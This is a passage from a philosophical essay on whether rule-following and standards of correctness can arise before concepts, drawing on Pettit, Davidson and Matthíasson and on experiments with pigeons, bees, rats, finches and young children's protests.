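Acting together changes this for the humanoids. For example, if they see a swimmer in trouble, they will form a chain into the water to reach him. Pettit relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that between about 400,000 and 150,000 years ago our ancestors had to forage and hunt together to survive, and who finds the same readiness to collaborate in very young children. Pettit argues that to gather plants with a partner, a humanoid has to know which sort of plant the partner is after, so she has to think about the sort and not only about the plants in front of her.

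Words would make this easier, and Pettit thinks other animals show how words could arise. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A chimpanzee that needs a stick from the next enclosure will reach for it, and its neighbour will usually hand it over. So the humanoids might well come to use a sound such as "tigroo" for one kind of animal.

Pettit denies that they would be following a rule for "tigroo" at this point. Suppose one of them calls out "Tigroo!" and her companion, looking at the same animal, won't join in. They may be puzzled, but nothing so far would make either of them think somebody had made a mistake. They can abandon the hunt. A humanoid who relied on her own responses would be no better off, since any animal she was disposed to call a tigroo would be one by her standard.

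Pettit describes his 2023 genealogy as a possible response to the charge of circularity that Miller made in *The Philosophy of Language* (2018). The circle seems most likely to lie in the shared goal of gathering a kind of plant. Two creatures would need only hunger and discrimination to strip the same bush while staying close together. But if they agree to look for a plant that neither can see, they have to be able to think of it in its absence and reject other plants along the way. That is a conceptual goal by any reasonable standard, and they need it to act jointly in the way Pettit describes, so acting jointly can't be what first gave it to them. The pressure to forage in groups may explain why this ability spread once some of our ancestors had it, but it doesn't explain what the ability consists in. Pettit comes close to conceding this when he allows that joint action and signs may have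 developed side by side, or that signs may even have been needed first.

He could reply that a goal is not a rule. If a creature can have a conceptual goal without having accepted a rule, then an account that starts with such goals doesn't presuppose rule-following, and Miller's charge fails. I think this reply is correct, but the account still takes the humanoids' goal for granted, and we wanted to know what makes tigroos the thing they are after.

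Alternatively, Pettit could deny that the goal is conceptual at this stage. A concept is something one can misapply, and the humanoids can't yet be wrong about what counts as a tigroo. But then it is odd to say that they have beliefs about tigroos as a class, or that the pigeon believes the door is triangular, since beliefs can be false. If the pigeon can have a false belief when it pecks at a square door in poor light, then error was possible before anyone acted jointly or taught anyone anything. Something else has to explain that, perhaps the function of whatever the pigeon uses to recognise doors. Teaching would then explain only how creatures came to notice mistakes they were already making.

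### What teaching adds

Teaching is the last stage of the account. An experienced humanoid works alongside a younger one, with the shared aim that the younger one learn a skill, such as recognising edible plants or making a tool. Pettit cites Kim Sterelny, who dates full apprenticeship to a few hundred thousand years ago. Sterelny thinks an earlier form existed a couple of million years ago, in which the young learned by trial and error among the finished and half-finished tools that adults left within reach.

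According to Pettit, humanoids who teach and learn will try to resolve a disagreement by looking for a hindrance or deferring to the majority, because they assume that there is one pattern for all of them to recognise. If a dispute never ends, they can decide that the property is vague, as baldness is.

Pettit's explanation depends on the step from "we differ" to "one of us is wrong", and it isn't clear that teaching forces anyone to take it. An apprentice who picks the wrong plant hasn't yet learned what her teacher is trying to teach her, but this makes only the apprentice wrong. If the teacher's own judgement sets the standard, the teacher can't be wrong, like the humanoid who can't mistake a tigroo. Pettit needs the teacher to accept that she could be wrong too. He says that the humanoids couldn't reject the assumption of a common pattern and still go on teaching, but this seems too strong.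 A grandmother can teach a child a dance by getting the child to move as she does, without supposing that there is something they might both get wrong.

Edible plants are a better case for Pettit. If a plant the teacher considers edible makes both teacher and learner ill, their illness shows that the teacher was wrong too. Here a basic biological goal provides a check on the teacher that teaching alone could not. But this check only separates plants that do the body good from those that don't, and Pettit's account is also supposed to cover games, tools and sums.

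Pettit compares the humanoids to a group of friends who know the way across a mountain park from A to B, although none of them could draw or describe it. At each landmark they have a fairly reliable inclination about where to go next, and if one of them goes astray, the others usually correct her. Pettit thinks the humanoids grasp a pattern in the same way, by having inclinations and being ready to correct them. But the friends are trying to get to B, so if they all take the same wrong turning, they will end up somewhere else and discover their mistake. When the humanoids all call some animal a tigroo, it is hard to see what could show them in a similar way that they were wrong.

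Pettit wants to allow that a whole group can be wrong. He mentions a suggestion that human beings have only recently become sensitive enough to violet to notice it, which would explain why it began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s. Earlier generations would then have missed a colour that was there all along. But this is an error only if their weaker eyesight counts as a hindrance and not just as a difference between them and us. Pettit's test for a hindrance assumes that both sides are after the same property. If two humanoids were after slightly different properties, the test could still find a "hindrance" in one of them. So the humanoids must actually share a target, not just assume that they do. On this account, they share one because they were born with similar sensitivities and have had similar training. Those shared dispositions fix what a tigroo is, and teaching and disagreement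 help the humanoids to discover when they have missed one.

### Two creatures and one object

Pettit calls this comparing of responses triangulation, and he cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who gave other people a larger role. If a dog barks when a cat comes into the garden, we would say that it is barking at the cat. But whenever the cat appears there is also a pattern of light on the dog's retina, and if we consider only the dog, it isn't obvious why the cat and not the light counts as what it is responding to. If a second creature reacts to both the cat and the dog's barking, the cat affects both animals, while the light on the dog's retina never reaches the second creature's eyes. Davidson thought that we can single out the object of a response only where two creatures respond to it and to each other.

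The triangle also makes error possible. If the two creatures normally react alike, and one of them reacts to the other's bark as if there were a cat when there isn't, things will not turn out as it expects. But Davidson didn't think this was enough for thought. Two wolves chasing a deer form such a triangle. The deer is also a large animal, a moving thing and something to eat, and we can't tell from the triangle which of these the wolves take it to be.

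Verheggen's version of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, requires language, because only conversation about a shared world can make someone aware that she may be mistaken. If that is right, error and conceptual goals both begin with conversation, and nobody wants a tomato before learning to talk about tomatoes.

Miller's charge doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't offer a reduction. She thinks the argument shows that nobody could give one, since any account of how standards of correctness arise has to presuppose creatures who are already committed to them. She offers a necessary condition, which doesn't explain how rule-following began. Human beings descend from animals that had no conversations, and Davidson admitted that we lack a good vocabulary for what lies between mindless creatures and creatures with thoughts.

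I also doubt that the condition is necessary. Other people make it much easier to discover one's mistakes, but to show that nobody could discover a mistake without them, Verheggen would have to show that a solitary creature could never do more than be surprised. The woman who bites into a pepper needs more than surprise to conclude that it wasn't a tomato, but it isn't obvious that she needs to talk to anyone.

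### Answers on an equilibrium

Matthíasson (2022), in *Rules as constitutive practices defined by correlated equilibria*, tries to explain how a group can have standards of correctness without assuming that its members aim to be correct. In game theory, a combination of choices is an equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only her own choice. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices are correlated because they depend on something the players share. Traffic lights are the usual example. If other drivers stop on red and go on green, my best choice is to do the same.

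Suppose two players have to answer the question "What is 57 + 68?" Each scores 1 if they both say 125 or both say 5, and 0 if their answers differ. The game has two equilibria, and the scores favour neither. The players settle on 125 because they have similar natures and training, which take the place of the traffic light. Matthíasson then extends the game to any number of players and every possible addition. The group's dispositions pick out one long series of answers, and adding correctly means giving the answers in that series. If the sceptic asks why Jones isn't taking part in the practice of quadding instead, Matthíasson replies that there is no such practice.

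Matthíasson has a good reply to the objection that the players need a conceptual goal. The objection is that they seem to want their answers to be the same, and telling whether two answers are the same takes some classifying. Matthíasson replies that if two people who want to have dinner together go to different restaurants, they will eat alone, whatever they or we mean by "the same restaurant". Biologists also use game theory to study bacteria, where the scores measure how well the bacteria reproduce, not what they want. In the game about addition, each player says what she is disposed to say, without trying to agree.

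But two hungry people can fail to get dinner, and it is harder to say what the players of the addition game get when their answers match. Matthíasson suggests that the score might mark successful communication. If successful communication means that one player has understood what the other meant, the scores presuppose meaning. If it means only that the players' dealings go well, the scores can't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only where the difference would never harm anyone's dealings. Either way, the scores don't make 125 the right answer, because they would be just as high if everyone said 5. The players' shared dispositions determine which answer is right, as they did for Pettit.

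Matthíasson also stipulates that a player who is disposed to give an answer believes, or would believe if she considered it, that the answer is correct. Elsewhere he says that he needs only the kind of reactions a trained animal has. It is hard to see how both can be true, because believing that one's answer is correct is at least as sophisticated as the sense of fit that Ginsborg has to take as given.

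A player makes a mistake when her answer is not on the equilibrium. To allow for mistakes that everyone makes, Matthíasson counts only stable dispositions, those a player would not be prepared to withdraw. Suppose an optical illusion makes two unequal lines look equal to a whole community. If these people have learned to measure with rulers, they would withdraw their judgement after measuring the lines, so they are wrong about the length even if nobody fetches a ruler. If they have only ever gone by how things look, "length" means something else in their language and they aren't wrong. This handles shared error better than an appeal to the majority does, but it depends on dispositions to correct judgements. Presumably someone who withdraws a judgement does so because she wants to get the length right, which is the sort of goal the scores were supposed to replace.

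Matthíasson responds to the objection from finitude by pointing out that we add long numbers one column at a time. However long the numbers are, a person can be disposed to deal with any column she comes to and then go on to the next. The sceptic will ask whether she is carrying or "quarrying", which is like carrying until some remote column and then requires a 2 where we would write a 1. Matthíasson answers that "carrying" means whatever the members of the practice are disposed to do at that column, which presupposes that they are disposed to do something there. A person's response to a pair of digits doesn't normally depend on how many columns she has done, and this counts against quarrying. But nobody could live long enough to reach the remote column, and Boghossian's objection to extending our dispositions to such cases seems to apply here too.

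Matthíasson accepts a surprising consequence of his account: nothing guides people when they apply their most basic concepts. He says our feeling that the meaning of "red" guides us is an illusion. People can follow the rule "If the light is red, stop!", but the concept of red isn't itself a rule, and they don't follow one when they apply it. He would therefore reject the fourth step of the circularity argument and say that rules depend on concepts, not the other way round. He has tried to explain how answers could come to be correct or incorrect before anyone followed a rule.

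### Skilled toolmakers

Jonathan Birch proposed in 2021 that our capacity for norms grew out of practical skill, especially toolmaking. People with a complicated skill monitor their performance against an internal standard of how it should go. Birch suggests that this ability evolved because such skills are hard to pass on, and that humans later extended it from technique to fairness, ritual and kinship. He also discusses how researchers could test this hypothesis.

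Stone tools would supply a check that doesn't depend on the group's opinion, which was missing when a whole group agreed about tigroos. Someone who strikes a flint at the wrong angle gets a flake that is too short to use, or ruins the stone, whatever she and her neighbours think of the blow. At the start, her goal can be just to get something that will cut meat, and she can find out whether a flake cuts without having a concept of a good flake.

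A standard of technique goes further than this. A clumsy blow sometimes produces a good flake by luck, and a flaw in the stone may spoil the result of a good blow. Someone who cares only about a sharp edge has no reason to be dissatisfied with the lucky blow. A toolmaker who is dissatisfied with it and tries to strike better next time is treating it as a mistake in how she worked. A young zebra finch also adjusts his song to match an internal standard, so this kind of monitoring may not require a concept. But if the toolmaker can pick out the same fault in an apprentice's work and show him what to change, it is hard to deny that she is classifying blows as good and bad. Birch's hypothesis could explain why this ability was useful. As with joint foraging, we would still need to know how a creature that cared only about the edge came to care about how it struck the stone.

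It is also hard to extend this explanation from working flint to arithmetic, because adding by quus produces no visible failure like a broken stone. Counting may be a partial exception, since it can begin as a technique with visible failures. If a forager cuts a notch in a stick for each fish she stores and crosses one off for each fish she takes out, a notch left over when the fish are gone shows that something went wrong. But she can only test her counting this way up to the number of fish she has.

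## Animal experiments on sorting things and pursuing outcomes

The foragers and humanoids in these explanations are imaginary, but psychologists have tested real animals for some of the abilities the explanations rely on. They have tested how well pigeons and honeybees can sort things they have never encountered before. They have also studied whether rats act in order to bring about particular outcomes, and what part hunger plays in this.

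### People in photographs

In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland projected hundreds of colour slides onto the side of a pigeon's chamber. The pigeon could get food by pecking a key only when a slide showed a person. The pigeons quickly learned to tell the two kinds of slide apart, and could do so even with slides they had never seen. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) reported that other researchers had replicated the result.

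The unfamiliar slides matter because the pigeons might have sorted a few hundred slides by remembering each one; pigeons have since learned to sort as many as 2,000 photographs. A pigeon can't remember a slide it has not seen, so these pigeons must have picked up something that the pictures of people had in common. It doesn't seem to have been a trivial cue such as brightness, because researchers looked for one and didn't find it. Aust and Huber showed in 2001 that pigeons doing this task attend to the human figure itself. *Target-defining features in a "people-present/people-absent" discrimination task by pigeons* (2002) describes further tests, with six pigeons, of what information in the figure they use.

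It is harder to say what a pigeon takes the figure to be. In 1982 Cerella trained pigeons to tell drawings of Charlie Brown from drawings of Lucy, Linus and other Peanuts characters. According to lecture notes from MIT, the pigeons couldn't tell intact Charlie Browns from ones that were missing parts, upside down or scrambled.

The pigeons treated a jumble of parts as Charlie Brown, but nothing in their training had shown them that the arrangement of the parts mattered. Every peck that had earned them food fitted both "Charlie Brown" and "Charlie Brown's parts in any order", much as everything the woman in the kitchen has ever reached for fits both tomatoes and tomappers. A philosopher invented tomappers, but Cerella seems to have found a deviant category that real pigeons use. If the pigeons' inclinations determine which category they learned, they learned the one that includes the jumble,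 and they were mistaken only by the experimenter's standard.

The review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that pigeons have learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, and benign samples of human breast tissue from malignant ones. A pathologist can say that a pigeon has got a sample wrong, because the pathologist wants to know about cancer, but as far as anyone can tell, the pigeon has only missed some food.

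Sorting of this kind may not even require much abstraction. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* points out that the members of an everyday category often look alike. Pigeons can do much worse when the members don't look alike. In an experiment that Herrnstein and others published in 1989, pigeons had to sort 80 figures, each a closed curve and a dot, by whether the dot was inside the curve. They had still not learned to after 49 sessions. The experimenters then coloured the insides of the curves bright red, and in later stages darkened the red until it matched the background. After this the pigeons could sort new figures to a limited extent.

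### Same and different

Sameness is a harder test, because one matching pair need not look like another. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, reviews the experiments on bees, beginning with one that he and his colleagues published in 2001. A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, into a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked with blue and the other with yellow. The arm that matched the sample held sugar water. The sample varied, and so did the side with the sugar water.

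One group of bees had 60 training trials with the two colours, and another had 60 with vertical and horizontal black-and-white stripes. Each group then saw the other's stimuli for the first time and chose the one that matched the sample. Bees also applied what they had learned between smells and colours. In a separate version of the task, they learned to choose whichever arm differed from the sample.

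A bee that had only come to prefer blue would have done badly in training, since blue was the right choice only after a blue sample. A bee could have learned to choose blue after blue and yellow after yellow, but this wouldn't have helped it with stripes. The transfer between smells and colours also avoids a problem with some earlier work on pigeons. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to match red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green, so the new colours were not really new to them. It's hard to see how a smell could resemble a colour in this way.

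Critics have suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, a forager's habit of staying with one kind of flower as long as it provides food. Giurfa answers that a bee stays with a flower because it has found food there, whereas the sample in the maze never provided any. Flower constancy would also make a bee fail when it has to choose the arm that differs. This reply seems right, but the bees were free-flying foragers, and Giurfa accepts that they may have brought relevant experience from earlier trips, although their choices at the start of training were random in some of these tasks.

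The other doubt concerns bumblebees. *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees* reports that ten bees learned to match an object to a picture, but when researchers tested eight of them on new pictures, only two chose the match. Giurfa dismisses a different bumblebee study because a whole colony flew about the arena at once. That objection doesn't apply here, since the researchers recorded each bee separately. Eight bees making one choice each are too few to show that bumblebees can't match objects to new pictures, but their results don't support the idea that other insects share the honeybee's ability.

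Giurfa concludes that honeybees use concepts, whatever the nature of their conceptual knowledge. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) also lists sameness and difference among the "abstract rules" that bees learn. The bees conform to a rule in Reiland's broad sense, even in cases that their training didn't cover. But this doesn't show that they have a standard, because they could succeed in simpler ways. If a bee's brain responds more weakly to something it has just met, the bee could solve the matching task by choosing the arm that produces the weaker response, and the opposite task by choosing the other arm. It would be relying on familiarity, without needing to compare the two things. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* describes simple networks modelled on the insect brain that can also learn sameness and difference, so the task doesn't seem to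 require a very elaborate mechanism.

Giurfa also reports that a bee's memory of the sample lasts about five seconds. Its successful choices therefore fit two rules, "choose what matches the sample" and "choose what you have met in the last five seconds". If the bee takes longer than five seconds and then enters the wrong arm, we can say that it broke the first rule or that the second no longer applied. A person who had forgotten the sample could still think that one of the arms was right without knowing which, but nothing in the bee's choices suggests that it can think this.

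### What a rat expects from a lever

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects the food and wants it, or because the food has built up a habit of pressing levers in that place. Experimenters tell these apart with outcome devaluation, which means making the food unattractive after the rat has learned to press for it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that they didn't have to work for. They then taught one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the other food. Experimenters create such an aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, around the time they eat the food. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything, the rats with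 an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group.

The controls had also developed an aversion to a food, so a general loss of appetite would not explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

The empty food tray matters as much as the illness, because if pressing had still delivered the food, a rat could have learned on the spot that pressing now brought something nasty. With no food arriving, the rat could only draw on two things it had learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, still uses devaluation as the test of whether a goal controls what an animal does.

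After much longer training, rats can fail the test, pressing about as often whether or not the food has lost its value. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned to press a different lever for each of several stimuli. After the experimenters gave some of them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning, these rats still chose the right lever, and pressed it as often as the controls did, until pellets began to arrive again. The value of the pellets played no part in their correct choices. An observer who counted only correct presses could not have distinguished them from rats that were pressing to get pellets.

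A rat that passes the test has a goal more specific than relieving its hunger, since it was hungry throughout and stopped working only for the food it had come to dislike. The goal is acquired, like that of Pettit's pigeon at the triangular doors. The rat has to discriminate one food from another to have this goal, but the experiment doesn't show that it has a standard for what counts as the food. If the lever delivered something else with the same taste, the rat might well keep pressing, and we couldn't say whether it had been fooled or had got what it wanted.

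### Whether hunger sets a goal

Balleine found in 1992 that hunger often doesn't make a rat work harder for food. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, describe one of his experiments. Rats that had plenty to eat learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them. Balleine then deprived some of them of food and tested them with the lever producing nothing. Hunger made rats press significantly more only if they had already eaten the new food while hungry. In the others, it had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed.

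The same thing happened in reverse. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that rats that learned to press while hungry and then ate their fill pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when full. Balleine and his colleagues call this incentive learning. On their view, a rat has to eat a food in a given state to learn how much that food is worth to it in that state.

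Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured solution of sugar or maltodextrin, then gave half of them unlimited water before a test in which the lever produced nothing. Among these sated rats, those that had earlier drunk the solution while sated pressed 40 per cent as often as in their last training session, compared with 107 per cent for those that had drunk it only when thirsty. The corresponding figures for the rats that were still thirsty were 53 and 66 per cent. So sated rats that had drunk the solution only when thirsty worked at least as hard as rats that were still thirsty.

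Lopez and Paredes-Olay then trained rats when they were not thirsty and tested some of them when they were. There were only seven rats in each of the four groups, but the pattern matched Balleine's. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already drunk the solution while thirsty. In a later session the lever produced the solution again, and both thirsty groups pressed much faster than the sated ones. The inexperienced rats had been thirsty in the first test too, but thirst didn't affect their pressing until they had drunk the solution while thirsty.

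Other results limit what we can conclude from this. Some of the rats' cages had a panel that they had to push to reach the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that changes in hunger affected how often the rats pushed the panel, even if they had never eaten the food at the new hunger level. When experimenters removed the panel, hunger directly affected lever-pressing too. In the early 1990s, Rescorla, using an apparatus without a panel, also found that rats worked less for a food after it had been paired with illness once, without having to taste it again first.

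Balleine and colleagues think that the position of an action in the sequence explains these differences. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, and then rewarded the sequence with sugar solution. Straight after this session, half of the rats had an injection that made them ill. The other half had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others, but the two groups did not differ in the first action. In another experiment, rats also performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar again after their illness.

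Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed in 1994, in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, that motivation affects behaviour in two ways. Hunger directly makes signals of food more attractive, even if the animal has never eaten that food when hungry. But the animal has to learn the value of what an action will bring. The further an action is from the food, the more it seems to depend on this second process. A forum post, *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, discusses rats that were deprived of salt for the first time and behaved as if they already knew that salt water would now be good. If they were responding to a signal for the salt, this would be an example of the first process. The theory has more difficulty explaining rats that learned while thirsty to work for sugar with one action and for salt water with another. When they became hungry, they favoured the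 action that had brought sugar, so hunger seems to have affected the value of the outcome directly.

So hunger gives an animal a bodily need, makes it ready to eat, and draws it towards signs of food, but it doesn't supply a goal for everything the animal does to get food. A rat that presses a lever some way ahead of a meal often also needs to have learned what that meal is worth when it is hungry. We rarely notice this need for learning because most animals have eaten their usual foods both when hungry and when full. *On the origin of the reward function*, which discusses Balleine's work, makes a similar distinction, in which evolution makes some outcomes attractive and learning helps determine when they are.

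This complicates the idea that an animal seeks food simply by being the kind of organism it is, but it doesn't support the view that all goals need rules. Balleine's rats lacked a mouthful of the food at the right moment, which is neither a concept nor a rule. They even provide a small example of correction in the service of a basic biological goal. A hungry rat that makes little effort to press for nourishing food is undervaluing it by the standard of what its body needs, and one meal can correct this. But the meal corrects only how much the rat wants the food, not what it counts as that food.

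### A finch that hears itself go wrong

A young zebra finch practising his father's song gets no food for a good attempt and needs no punishment for a bad one. *Correctness is its own reward*, a recent paper on how he learns, argues that a learner without outside rewards must construct its own measure of good performance, presumably by comparing what it hears with what it is trying to produce.

Gadagkar and colleagues reported in 2016 that some dopamine neurons in songbirds respond to errors in the bird's own singing. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, by some of the same researchers, adds that fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the brain region studied connect to the circuits that control song, but that these were the neurons that carried the error signal. Most of those that connect to other parts of the motor system carried no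 information about the song.

To study such errors, researchers often play noise to a bird as it sings, so that it hears something wrong even if it sang normally. The bird gradually changes its song to avoid the noise. The paper on place preference gives a reason to doubt that this is just because birds dislike noise. Noise of this kind could make birds prefer a place, while a flash of light drove them away from one. The birds seem to avoid the noise only as part of their song, as we would expect if they were comparing the song with a standard.

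The dopamine seems to contribute to the learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young zebra finches imitate their tutors poorly if they lose dopamine in a brain region called Area X. In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) gave adult Bengalese finches tiny headphones that made their own songs sound higher or lower. Losing dopamine impaired the birds' ability to adapt to the change. But it also made their pitch fall over several days whatever they heard, so the damage may have affected their singing as well as their ability to correct it.

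Whether the finch is following a rule again depends on how much rule-following requires. His memory of his father's song is general in that any number of performances can match it, and comparing his own singing with it helps determine how he sings next. He is probably following a rule on Reiland's broad definition of a rule, combined with Sellars's undemanding kind of guidance. He also passes Bauer's test, since something in him corrects departures from the pattern because they are departures. He isn't following a rule on Boghossian's view, because nothing suggests that the song is his reason for singing as he does. A thermostat also compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference, but few people would say that it has accepted a rule about the temperature.

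Whichever definition we choose, the finch's model already contains every note he has to sing, so matching it is more like copying numbers from a neighbour than adding 2.

The finch may also be trying to match either his father's song or only his memory of it. Suppose he has misremembered one of his father's notes and now sings exactly what he remembers. His neurons would presumably register a success. But if the purpose of the mechanism is to copy the father's song, he is still singing it wrong, and practice will not reveal the mistake to him. A person learning a tune can suspect that she has misremembered it and ask to hear it again. She treats her memory as fallible, and the recordings give no sign that a finch does.

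### Testing for guidance

Adams and Dickinson's method can show that something guides an animal, because it changes one thing the guidance would depend on and then tests the animal before new rewards can teach it anything. The rat presses less when the food loses its value, so its expectation of food helps to produce the pressing. Although expecting food is not the same as grasping a rule, one could try to test for guidance by a rule in the same way, by separating what is correct from what is rewarded.

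The experiments with bees and pigeons never separate sorting correctly from getting a reward. If an experimenter started rewarding a bee for choosing the arm that didn't match, it would presumably learn to choose that arm, as the bees in the opposite task did. We couldn't tell whether it had learned a new rule or was being rewarded for breaking the old one. There may be no difference for the bee, but there is for a schoolchild. If her teacher gives her a sweet for saying that 19 + 19 is 28, she may say it again for another sweet while still thinking that the answer is 38. The finch comes closest to showing such a difference, since he gets no outside reward for matching his father's song and changes a note to avoid a noise that he doesn't avoid elsewhere.

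Even a clear result of this kind would show that the animal was guided by a standard only in the sense of being sensitive to what the standard requires. It wouldn't show that the animal had accepted the standard as a reason, which Boghossian requires. We judge this in people partly by how they explain their actions when asked, and pigeons can't give such explanations.

No set of trials could exclude every deviant rule, but the same is true of a person's answers to sums. So this can't be a reason to think that people follow rules and bees don't.

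## How children and animals correct one another

A bee that flies into the wrong arm of a maze gets no sugar water, but other bees don't correct it. People often correct one another's mistakes, starting in early childhood. Three-year-olds will tell a puppet that it is playing a game wrongly, even though nothing they need depends on how it plays. Psychologists have used these corrections to study what children understand about rules before they can explain them. Researchers have looked for similar behavior in groups of animals, with less success.

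### A puppet that plays wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. An experimenter made a bat from two pieces of wood, used it to push a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet arrived, said it was going to dax, and tilted the board.

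Both methods get the block into the gutter, so a child who cared only about where the block ended up would have no reason to protest. She might still protest because she preferred the bat. To test for this, the researchers ran a control condition in which the experimenter presented the two methods as equally good and named neither. Max then said only that he was going to show the child something, and tilted the board as before. A child who only disliked tilting should have protested just as much in this condition.

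The researchers coded the children's reactions from video. "No! It does not go like this!" counted as normative protest, because it appeals to how the thing is done. "Take the stick!" counted as imperative protest, because a child might say it only because she wants to see the stick. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds did not, but when the researchers included imperative protests, both age groups protested more when tilting was a mistake.

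A second experiment had a stricter control. Another 24 three-year-olds learned a game called daxing, in which they rolled a two-coloured block like a die and could put a block through a hole in a wall only if blue came up. Max then used the blocks for building, after saying either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The children watched the same act in both cases, but they protested much more if he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds who learned a simpler game showed the same pattern, though they protested almost entirely with commands.

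These children seem to be holding Max to a conceptual goal. He has said that he wants to dax, and they classify what he does as not daxing. Hunger and pain don't determine whether tilting a board is daxing. It is less clear where the children draw the boundary, because nobody tested whether they would count pushing the block with a spoon as daxing.

### One act with a piece of rubbish

The children in these games had heard an adult name the right way to play. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) had the adults act without naming a right way. In each of two experiments, they divided 48 three-year-olds into three groups. An adult rummaged in a bag, took out an odd object and something that could serve as a tool, and did something pointless with them, such as holding the tool level and pushing the object along with it. For the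 first group, the adult caught the child's eye beforehand. For the second, a stranger did it at the next table without looking at the child. For the third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!" The puppet, who had been asleep, then got much the same result in a different way.

Each child had four trials, so the highest possible score was 4. The averages in the first experiment were 1.56 when the adult addressed the child, 1.13 when the stranger acted on purpose and 0.38 when the act was accidental. The second experiment used junk from a rubbish bag, such as a damaged snail shell or crumpled paper. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but the difference between deliberate acts and accidents remained.

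Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily take a single deliberate act as binding on everyone, but protest was rare even after deliberate acts. In the second experiment, children objected in fewer than one trial in four, which the researchers suggest may be partly because they were shy. The researchers also scored "You should not do it this way!" the same as a command, a silent demonstration or telling on the puppet, so we can't tell from the averages how many children thought the puppet was wrong.

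The result still bears on Ginsborg's account, in which the child who says 42 need not think that a child who says 43 has made a mistake. Some of these three-year-olds apparently did think that someone who acted differently had made a mistake, though they had seen only one act. That act fitted many rules, since the adult had held the tool level and had also laughed on taking it out of the bag. The children who protested took the use of the tool as the part to copy, and they could only have got this from their own inclinations, since nobody had told them.

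### Wrong or only unexpected

A child who says "That's wrong!" may mean less by it than an adult would. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) offers three other explanations for such protests in the daxing game. The child may be defending the adult's authority, trying to help the puppet Max because he seems unable to dax, or showing irritation that Max says one thing and does another.

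The researchers acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five, to compare how they responded when someone broke a rule and when someone didn't do what he had announced. Nearly all the children could state the rule about traffic lights, but only five said anything when a toy child crossed the road on red. When a toy child announced that he would cross the road and then walked across the yard instead, 15 spoke up, although the light was green and he had broken no traffic rule. When the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures, 15 of 32 children protested in normative terms, so the story format doesn't explain the silence about the red light.

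This is a serious difficulty for anyone who infers from protest that children understand social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises another, that the rules which define a game are not social norms. But the circularity argument concerns a weaker kind of normativity, namely whether a creature can treat a response as a mistake relative to a goal that involves concepts. A child who objects to the walk across the yard seems to do this. Six of the 15 used normative words, such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!" They were correcting the figure by the goal he had announced, which required them to recognise that crossing a yard isn't crossing a street. Similarly, a child who helps a clumsy puppet to dax must already think the puppet hasn't managed to.

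The mismatch between word and deed can't explain all the protests either. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which an ordinary use of an object was a mistake at one place in the room and acceptable at another. Brandl and colleagues themselves list this among the studies in which the puppet's words and acts did not conflict. Adult authority is not the only possible explanation either. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children of three and a half at a pretend tea party gave up their own choice more often for what people "always" do than for what someone happened to like, whether they heard it from an adult or another child. They gave way to the norm only 28 per cent of the time, however.

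Cecilia Heyes prefers a more radical alternative in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. On her view, the child expects the puppet to do what the adult did, finds it unpleasant when the puppet doesn't, and acts to bring the familiar behaviour back. By this age some children have discovered that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words", which tend to change what other people do. A child could use these words to get the behaviour she expects without having any idea of a rule.

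The simplest form of this explanation doesn't fit the results. Building with blocks was surely more familiar to the children than daxing, and they objected to it only when Max had said he would dax. In the experiments with the bag, children saw the same movement whether the adult made it on purpose or by accident, but they protested less after an accident. Heyes can answer that children expect people to repeat what someone meant to do, and to do what they said they would. She proposes tests such as making the right and wrong acts equally familiar, or rewarding children selectively. If children stopped protesting once both acts were equally familiar, that would strongly support her explanation.

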